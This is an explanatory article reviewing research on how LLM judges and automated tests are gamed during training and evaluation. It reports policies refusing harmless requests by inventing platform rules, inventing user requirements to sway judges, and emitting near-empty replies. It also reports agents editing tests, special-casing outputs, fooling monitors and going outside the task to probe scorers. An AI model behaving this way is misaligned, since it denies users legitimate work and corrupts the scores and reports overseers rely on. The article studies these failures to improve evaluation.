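*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* measured the effect with 97 queries from two public test collections. The researchers used the human grades to rank passages in the best possible order, then made worse versions by swapping good passages for bad ones. They compared these orderings with the output of real rankers. The table shows some of the scores for the 2019 collection.

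| Ranking | Score from human grades | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword method | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a language-model ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Best possible order, with the first and last passages exchanged | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Best possible order | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Both constructed orderings are better than every ranker by the human grades but worse than the two language-model rankers by Gemini's. BM25 gained about 0.2 under Gemini's grades while the best possible order lost a little, so the judge did not just grade everything more generously.

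The comparison somewhat exaggerates the judge's error. The researchers built the best order from the same human grades that they used to score it, so no other order could score higher. A second group of human assessors would also have disagreed with the first on some passages and given the best order a lower score. But random disagreement would not obviously favour language-model rankers.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) created the circularity on purpose, using systems submitted to a 2024 evaluation campaign run by TREC, a long-standing series of search evaluations. UMBRELA, a widely used relevance judge, had ranked the original submissions much as human assessors did. The researchers then used UMBRELA to reorder each system's results and graded them with UMBRELA again. The scores rose well above the 0.68 to 0.72 that the reordered results earned from human grades. Among the top 20 systems,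 the correlation between UMBRELA's ranking and the human ranking fell to 0.44, even though the same judge had agreed with people on the original submissions.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* reports that one entry in the campaign had already been built to exploit this. It came fifth under automatic grading and 28th under human grading.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used rankers as judges and found that each judge rated the ranker it was built from highest, followed by others from the same family. These judges outperformed UMBRELA in 40 to 50 per cent of cases, so the bias was not confined to poor judges.

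The passages themselves can also mislead relevance judges. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that language models consistently gave inflated grades to passages that did not meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence. The grades could be very sensitive to passage length and superficial word cues.

Rewriting, however, did not raise relevance grades in the one large-scale experiment that tried it, even though the rewriter and the judge came from the same model family. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite 4,000 passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade both versions. Better prose has little bearing on whether a passage answers a query, which is all a relevance judge has to decide. It may count in a text's favour when a judge of peer reviews decides whether the text is good.

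### Judges that only match an answer

Answer matchers have the narrowest task of any judge, which is to check whether an answer agrees with a known one. They held up well when Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues tried to deceive them in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (January 2026).

They used difficult exam questions from two datasets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Two language models answered each question normally in three or four sentences, then answered it again in three ways intended to gain marks:

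- The verbose answers ran to between 10 and 15 sentences.
- The contradictory answers gave the correct option first and a conflicting option later.
- The strategic answers were vague and mentioned several possibilities when the model was unsure.

Four matchers then compared the answers with the reference. On average, the normal answers scored higher than the manipulated ones, except when the smallest matcher, Gemma 2 2B, marked answers to the GPQA questions. It accepted too many answers in general, and on some question sets it accepted all of them.

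The strategic style succeeded more often when the matcher could give partial marks. When GPT-4.1 mini was the matcher and could only mark answers "correct" or "incorrect", the strategic style turned a rejected answer into an accepted one on 1 to 4 per cent of GPQA questions. When it could give partial marks, the strategic answer scored higher than the normal one on 33 to 49 per cent of them. This exaggerates the difference, because a rise of a tenth of a mark counted as a success on the partial scale. But on that scale, the strategic style also slightly raised the average score in seven of 16 combinations of matcher, answering model and question type, all involving the weaker of the two answering models.

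The experiment has an important weakness as a test of the matchers. Khatore and colleagues asked the models for new answers instead of editing finished ones, and the strategic instructions told the models that accuracy was unnecessary, so the new answers may have scored lower because they were worse. The contradictory answers are a cleaner test, since the model saw the options and was told to include the most correct one. The matchers still tended to reject them, which is the right result for an answer that asserts two incompatible things.

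The matchers were also tested only against fixed instructions. The judge in the constant-reply experiment resisted fixed attempts at persuasion too, until the researchers exploited a structural weakness and searched for better wording. A matcher might fail in the same way. Giving a judge the correct answer does not always make it safe either. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, Llama-2 70B had the correct answer and still accepted replies consisting only of the word "Sure".

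### Easy cases, hard cases and newer judges

A reference alone does not explain why the matchers did so well. The judges that Xu and colleagues inflated also had references, but they had to give an overall score for quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of 30 manipulation tests when it gave overall quality scores and none when it made narrower judgements inside an information-based metric. The judge's task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

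Padding is probably among the easier manipulations for many current judges to resist. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judges, covering about 541,000 judgements, that found only negligible bias towards long answers. But it argues that a judge with none of the surface biases tested so far can still miss a change in what it is supposed to measure. Its example is whether a scientific claim goes beyond the evidence. Someone can make a claim too strong by deleting one hedge, or too broad by extending it from the patients in a trial to all patients. These edits barely change length or style, so a test for padding would not show whether the judge notices them.

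Test sets for judges can have the same flaw. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes one on which a rule based only on response length matched the labels better than the judge did. A high score on such a set could mean that the judge had learned to measure length.

It is unclear whether newer and stronger judges resist manipulation better. In the August 2026 tests, the three newer judges failed 18 to 20 manipulation tests and GPT-4o-mini failed 26, which suggests some improvement. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only two fewer tests than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

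Researchers often check newer judges against one another instead of trying to inflate their scores. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, used GPT-5.4-mini as its main judge and repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two judges agreed on 81 to 92 per cent of individual verdicts, and their rankings of 11 models on the main measure correlated at 0.91. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one judge's peculiarities, but two judges that agree this closely can still both give extra marks to the same rewritten answer.

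## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Training a policy on a judge's scores can expose weaknesses that a fixed set of manipulations misses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* to compare judges that gave a score immediately with judges that reasoned in writing first.

Like Gao and his colleagues in 2022, they used a stronger model instead of human raters, in this case gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers. This gold judge scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it. The non-reasoning judges learned only to reproduce its scores, while the reasoning judges also learned to copy its written reasoning. The reasoning judges then went through a round of reinforcement learning, which mainly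 taught them to finish their verdicts in the right format.

The researchers then trained three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Each policy wrote eight answers to each instruction. To track progress, the researchers had both the training judge and the gold judge score each policy's answers to 1,000 instructions it had not seen.

Most policies trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually got that judge's top score of 9. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell sharply, whatever the size of the training judge. Larger training judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested.

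With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the training scores again ended close to 9, but this time the gold scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Among the reasoning judges, only the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced policies whose gold scores fell.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Agreement with the gold judge did not predict which judges the policies would exploit. The table gives agreement on 738 ordinary examples as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

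| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without copying the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Ended high |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Ended high |

The judge given rubrics written by the gold judge had the highest agreement of the five, yet the policies trained against it still learned to exploit it. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement, but the gold judge rated the policies trained against it highly. Differences of a point or two could be chance in a test of this size, in which case a developer has even less reason to choose a judge by these figures.

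Copying the gold judge's reasoning made a large difference, as the third and fourth rows show. The two judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, but it gave low scores to policies trained against the one that had been trained with reinforcement learning alone.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before giving a score. Their agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively. Policies trained against the version that reasoned least gained training reward fastest and gamed the judge most severely. The middle version produced better policies, but on average the version that reasoned longest produced the best ones. In this comparison, higher agreement did go with better policies, as scored by the gold judge.

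### What the highest-scoring policies wrote

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse the user's request. It invented a platform rule that forbade exactly what the user wanted, marked the answer as finished, and added an assessment that called the refusal correct. The researchers found this strategy in all 100 answers they inspected. The gold scores alone would have suggested that long reasoning had largely solved the problem.

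In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on changing one's habits to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented rule. In its written reasoning, the gold judge treated the rule as genuine, and it gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

The judge's instructions already warned it about answers written to get a high score and told it to treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues had added this warning because policies in their preliminary runs produced such answers. After finding the refusals, they rewrote the instructions to target that pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

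The refusals also received high scores from a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a newer version of one of the benchmarks that the constant reply beat, and it can use GPT-4.1 to compare each answer with a baseline model's. The scores below are win rates corrected for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, judge that compares two answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
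| Llama policy, judge that scores one answer | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |

By this measure, a small model that had learned to refuse harmless requests scored higher than Gemini 2.5 at creative writing. It did much less well on the hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics problems, perhaps because a refusal is harder to pass off as a good answer to these. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so success with one judge does not guarantee success with another.

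The second row of the table comes from a smaller experiment with judges that picked the better of two answers. The reward for each of the policy's answers was its win rate against the others in its group. This required many more verdicts than scoring each answer once, and training took about six times as long. A group's average win rate also stays near one half whether the answers improve or get worse, so the researchers tracked progress by comparing the policy with GPT-4o.

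The results followed the same pattern. The non-reasoning judge picked the same answer as the gold judge 90.0 per cent of the time, and the policy trained against it exploited it severely. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 94.8 per cent of the time, and the policy trained against it earned high gold scores by deception. This policy answered the request but added requirements that the user had never made and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and mark the other answer down for ignoring them. Without the correction for style, the policy won 99.2 per cent of the creative writing comparisons and 97.2 per cent of those on hard prompts.

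### When the gold judge makes the same mistake

A gold judge can reveal gaming only if it does not share the mistake that the policy exploits. Suppose the training judge scores an answer *Q* + *C* + *A* and the gold judge scores it *Q* + *C* + *B*, where *Q* is the answer's quality, *C* is an error both judges make, *A* is an error only the training judge makes, and *B* is an error only the gold judge makes. The difference between the scores is *A* − *B*.

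If a policy learns to raise *A*, the gap between the training score and the gold score grows, and a researcher who plots both will see it. If the policy learns to raise *C*, both scores rise together. For example, if a refusal has a quality of 1 and both judges overrate it by 8, both give it a 9.

This would account for the results with both kinds of judge. The non-reasoning judges probably had weaknesses that the gold judge did not share. Copying the gold judge's reasoning may have made the smaller judges' mistakes more like the gold judge's, so a policy that learned to deceive them could also deceive the gold judge. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical to its effectiveness. Both explanations could be true, since a judge can learn another judge's strengths and weaknesses from the same examples.

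A fall in the gold score is therefore easier to interpret than a rise. If it falls while the training score rises, at least one judge must be wrong about the new answers. If both rise, the answers may be better, or the judges may be making the same mistake. For the same reason, the earlier overoptimisation curves may show quality peaking later than it did.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both judged the same refusals favourably, even though they differed in how they judged, what they judged and how they were prompted. Both models come from the same company, so the result doesn't show how a gold judge from another company would have done, though choosing one should make shared errors less common.

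### A policy that stopped answering

Attempts to bluff the answer matchers that Khatore and colleagues tested mostly failed. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which this kind of judge failed almost completely. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted or rejected each response by comparing it with a reference answer.

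During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting model surged. The researchers then gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94 per cent of them with only the same short phrase, of the kind that introduces a line of reasoning. Nearly all the other replies were similar openings. The judge marked about 90 per cent of these replies correct.

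The same judge had agreed with human markers at a kappa of 0.88 on 500 ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues tested other judges for the same weakness, using ten near-empty replies, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to questions from five datasets. The last column gives the highest acceptance rate for any one reply on any one dataset.

| Judge | Kappa with human markers | Near-empty replies accepted, average | Highest rate |
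|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Omni-Judge, a specialised marker | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The last three judges agreed with people about equally well, but Llama 3 70B accepted near-empty replies roughly six times as often as the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12.4 per cent of them on average, and 57.7 per cent at worst. Newer models may do better, but an average of 12 per cent is enough for training to reinforce an empty reply to questions that the policy cannot answer.

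Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the response and the reference to compare. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on open-ended questions, so the explanation seems to fit mathematics better than other subjects.

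### Rewards based on rubrics

A judge that scores answers against a rubric should rely less on vague impressions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a judge decided whether an answer met each criterion. The reward was the weight of the criteria the answer met divided by the weight of all the criteria.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verdicts but took no part in the training. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They defined the exploitation rate as

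weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
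| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Here the judge with higher agreement was much harder to exploit. Even so, it would be hard to predict from agreement of 82.9 per cent that most of the new credit late in training would be undeserved. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of all the medical criteria on the untrained model's answers. The exploitation rate would be higher than that even without gaming, because it counts only newly credited criteria, but this does not explain why it rose during training. The medical results were similar for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

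In 36 per cent of its errors, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, the answer might tell a patient to stop taking a drug when the criterion also required telling the patient to see a doctor. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions. These proportions barely changed during training, so the policy gained more and more credit from the same kinds of error.

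Results on HealthBench supported the panel's verdicts. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same panel to compare the trained policy with the original model. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained version on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

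The rubrics probably explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90 per cent of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 9 per cent. After training, the policy met many more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second. It could raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, even though more of the claims were wrong. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to criteria that reward content, so a rising HealthBench score does not show whether the answers got better.

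The panel's verdicts without rubrics are also only language models' opinions. But the same three models reversed their preference when the question changed, so a gold score depends on the question the gold judge is asked as well as on which model is the judge.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same problem in policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They learned to satisfy the training judge on medical and scientific rubrics, but a stronger judge did not rate their answers as better.

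### Planting a weakness in the judge

In most training runs, nobody knows in advance what a policy will exploit, so it is hard to tell when gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the weakness themselves. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. They tested four features, which were particular words, good wishes to the reader, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They tried each one with Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions.

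The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. To date the start of gaming, the researchers looked for a widening gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and for the feature becoming more common among high-scoring answers. By these signs, gaming began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

Much of the difference in timing seems to depend on whether the feature tends to accompany good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps, before any gaming had begun, with an odds ratio. They divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On the instruction tasks, the results were:

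| Planted feature | Odds ratio | Gaming began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On the health questions, too, gaming began earlier for features with higher odds ratios. A plausible reason is that training for good answers also makes their usual features more common, so the policy comes across the bonus sooner. Training for quality at first discourages features associated with bad answers. Six cases are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, the cues that help a judge agree with people on ordinary text may be among the first that a policy learns to overuse.

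In the other two cases, the policy had not learned to exploit the bonus by the end of training. The researchers think the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in that time. A short run without gaming may therefore show only that the policy has not yet found the weakness.

On a separate instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without any bonus scored 33.3. The three policies that had learned to exploit a bonus on these tasks scored between 23.7 and 27.3. This decline barely showed in the Arena-Hard scores. The policy that praised itself had the lowest score on the instruction-following test, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the original model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bonus.

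### Legal answers without an answer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, replaced the judge with a simple formula that rewarded only the look of legal writing. The reward rose with the number of citations, legal terms and words, whether or not the answer was correct. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and instructed it to end each response with a line giving the answer.

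| Measure on 320 new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the model may not have become worse at legal reasoning. The researchers limited responses to 256 tokens, but their formula rewarded lengths of up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. The model learned to write up to the limit, so the answer line would often have been cut off. When it did give an answer, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent before training. However, the 65.7 per cent is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set, accuracy among the answers given fell.

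Sahoo and Shenk have not yet tested a higher token limit, which would show whether the policy had learned to avoid answering or had run out of room. Either way, the reward did not encourage leaving room for an answer. Their results come from a single training run. A judge that also scored correctness would probably not fail this badly, so the experiment is an extreme example of what can happen when a judge gives too much credit for style.

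### What the training score concealed

In all these experiments, someone who saw only the training score would have concluded that training was going well.

| Experiment | Training score | When trouble appeared | Other judges and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, non-reasoning judges | Reached or neared the maximum | Later with larger judges | The gold judge marked the policies down |
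| Liu and colleagues, 4B and 8B reasoning judges | Neared the maximum | Gold scores jumped after 700–1,000 steps | The gold judge was deceived, and so was GPT-4.1 by the Llama policy |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 90% accepted as correct | When responses shrank | Acceptance of near-empty replies varied widely |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Rose to the end or nearly so | The panel's scores peaked mid-training | The panel rejected much of the new credit |
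| Wang and colleagues, six cases | Kept rising | Steps 68–478 | Arena-Hard barely registered the damage |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Rose throughout | Accuracy had fallen by step 30 | They tested no other judges |

The step numbers are not directly comparable across studies because the amount of text per step differs. Sahoo and Shenk used 32 responses per update, while Liu's group used batches of 1,024. The timing can still be informative within a single experiment. In the legal study, accuracy had already dropped from 50 to 33 per cent by step 45 of 476, so stopping early would have helped only if someone had been checking the answers from the start.

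The evidence on transfer is also less complete than the table suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues count credit as exploitation only when all three panel members reject it, so they miss cases where the policy deceived even one member. The true exploitation rate could therefore be higher, and the study cannot show how often gaming carries over from the training judge to stronger ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needed no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference between the two should shrink as the policy learns what the rubrics reward. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training score continued to rise. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps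 of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but it would not reveal a flaw in the rubrics themselves.

Anyone reading the outputs would have spotted some of these failures at once, such as an empty reply or a refusal to write an essay. The medical answers are harder to check because they stayed on topic and became more complete as their errors multiplied. A reader would need to know enough medicine to notice which of the added claims were false.

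## Agents and developers that exploit the scoring procedure

The policies in the previous section raised their scores by changing what the judge read. Agents and developers can also raise a score by exploiting the procedure that produces it. An agent is a language model that works through a long task with tools such as a code editor. It can sometimes satisfy or alter the tests a program has to pass without doing the task. A developer can measure many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

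### Passing tests without doing the task

Automatic tests can score many coding tasks without a judge. Tests apply the same check every time and are unaffected by style, but they cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a program has to recognise prime numbers, and the tests use 7, 9 and 12. A program that only stores the answers for those three numbers gets the same score as one that works for every number.

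METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports many cases of AI systems gaming their scores, which is commonly called "reward hacking". METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Most of the examples come from o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and it wrote one that returned the answer the scorer had already calculated.

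METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in at least 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. The agent could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made loopholes easier to find. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they run in different software, so METR could not tell which difference mattered.

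These rates are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the records of each run, and staff then checked the suspicious runs by hand. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, the first found three cases and the second found four, with two in common, for a total of five. If the methods missed cases independently, the best estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. Both methods could easily miss the same subtle cases, though, so the true number may be higher.

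o3 often seemed to recognise that it was not doing what the user wanted. After it had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR then added various instructions to one task, ran each prompt 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026) reprints the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.

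| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the wordings in the table came close to stopping the behaviour. With 20 runs, the difference between 70 and 80 per cent is only two runs, which is too small to tell whether any wording helped or made things worse.

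People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. This comparison makes people look slightly more honest than they were, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did.

METR also points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations. An agent that cheats there is probably repeating behaviour that earned rewards in similar settings during training.

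### Tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat. The researchers took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that doubles a number while a test expects it to turn 2 into 5. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a faulty test. A program that passes must have broken the instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate, and nobody has to judge whether a pass was honest, as they would on an ordinary task.

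The researchers made two versions of every task. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that demands a different answer to the same input. The tasks include 349 from SWE-bench, which asks agents to repair real software, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model made the changes, so the researchers checked that neither the known correct repair nor an empty one would pass the altered SWE-bench tests. They couldn't do a similar check on the LiveCodeBench problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

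GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some of the apparent cheating on one-off tasks may be innocent, because an agent could take the test as a correction to the instructions. That is much less likely on the conflicting tasks, where two tests contradict each other, so the 54 per cent figure is stronger evidence of cheating.

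Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction not to. Others instead wrote programs that behaved differently when tested. OpenAI's models used a mix of methods on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program quite well even to cheat.

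The rates also changed greatly with the set-up. All the figures in the next table are for conflicting tasks.

| Change to the set-up | Tasks | Agent | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% to 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% to 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% to 50% |
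| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% to 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% to 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all agents | 33% to 38% |

The strict prompt worked far better for GPT-5 on the short problems than any of METR's additions did for o3. This may be because the strict prompt gave the agent an alternative to cheating, which was to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests, whereas METR's additions mostly just ruled out cheating. But the models and tasks also differed, and o3 cheated on 33 per cent of the short problems even with the strict prompt.

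Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those versions and stopped them from editing the tests, but did not stop other methods of cheating.

Zhong and colleagues also used two Claude models as monitors to look for cheating in the records of successful runs. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the monitor accepted the agent's explanation that its change preserved compatibility with older software. A plausible argument can mislead a monitor because it judges by reading text.

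An agent that can solve a task has less reason to cheat, so a cheating rate of 54 per cent on impossible tasks cannot be applied to passes on ordinary ones. Newer studies of ordinary benchmarks give more direct, though less certain, evidence. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by Cursor, a coding software company, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model classified 63 per cent of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero also cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts on an early version of another coding benchmark.

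CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, searched the records of its own agent evaluations. It found that some agents had come across existing solutions and some had gamed the grader. Its staff checked each reported success by hand.

It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among the GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same general pattern, except that the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark of long coding tasks, found less cheating among more capable models.

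Agents may also go outside the task to find out how an evaluator will score them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

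### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating makes it harder to say how capable a model is, even when the evaluator detects it. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, not the model.

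METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
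| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. The largest is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model.

Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if we leave out the four cheating runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below 20 hours by the first rule, exactly 20 by the second and above 20 by the third.

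Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent completes the task without cheating. This can understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the four tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent gets a passing mark, which partly reflects how easy the tests are to exploit. Leaving the runs out measures how well the agent does when it doesn't cheat. If it tends to cheat on tasks it cannot solve, the remaining tasks will be easier for it, and the result will overstate its ability. In the example, the agent's success rate with cheating blocked could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

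For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the runs also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set are meant to take 16 hours or more, so estimates of 71 or 270 hours rely on extending a trend well past most of the data.

The choice of rule can also change which model ranks first. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

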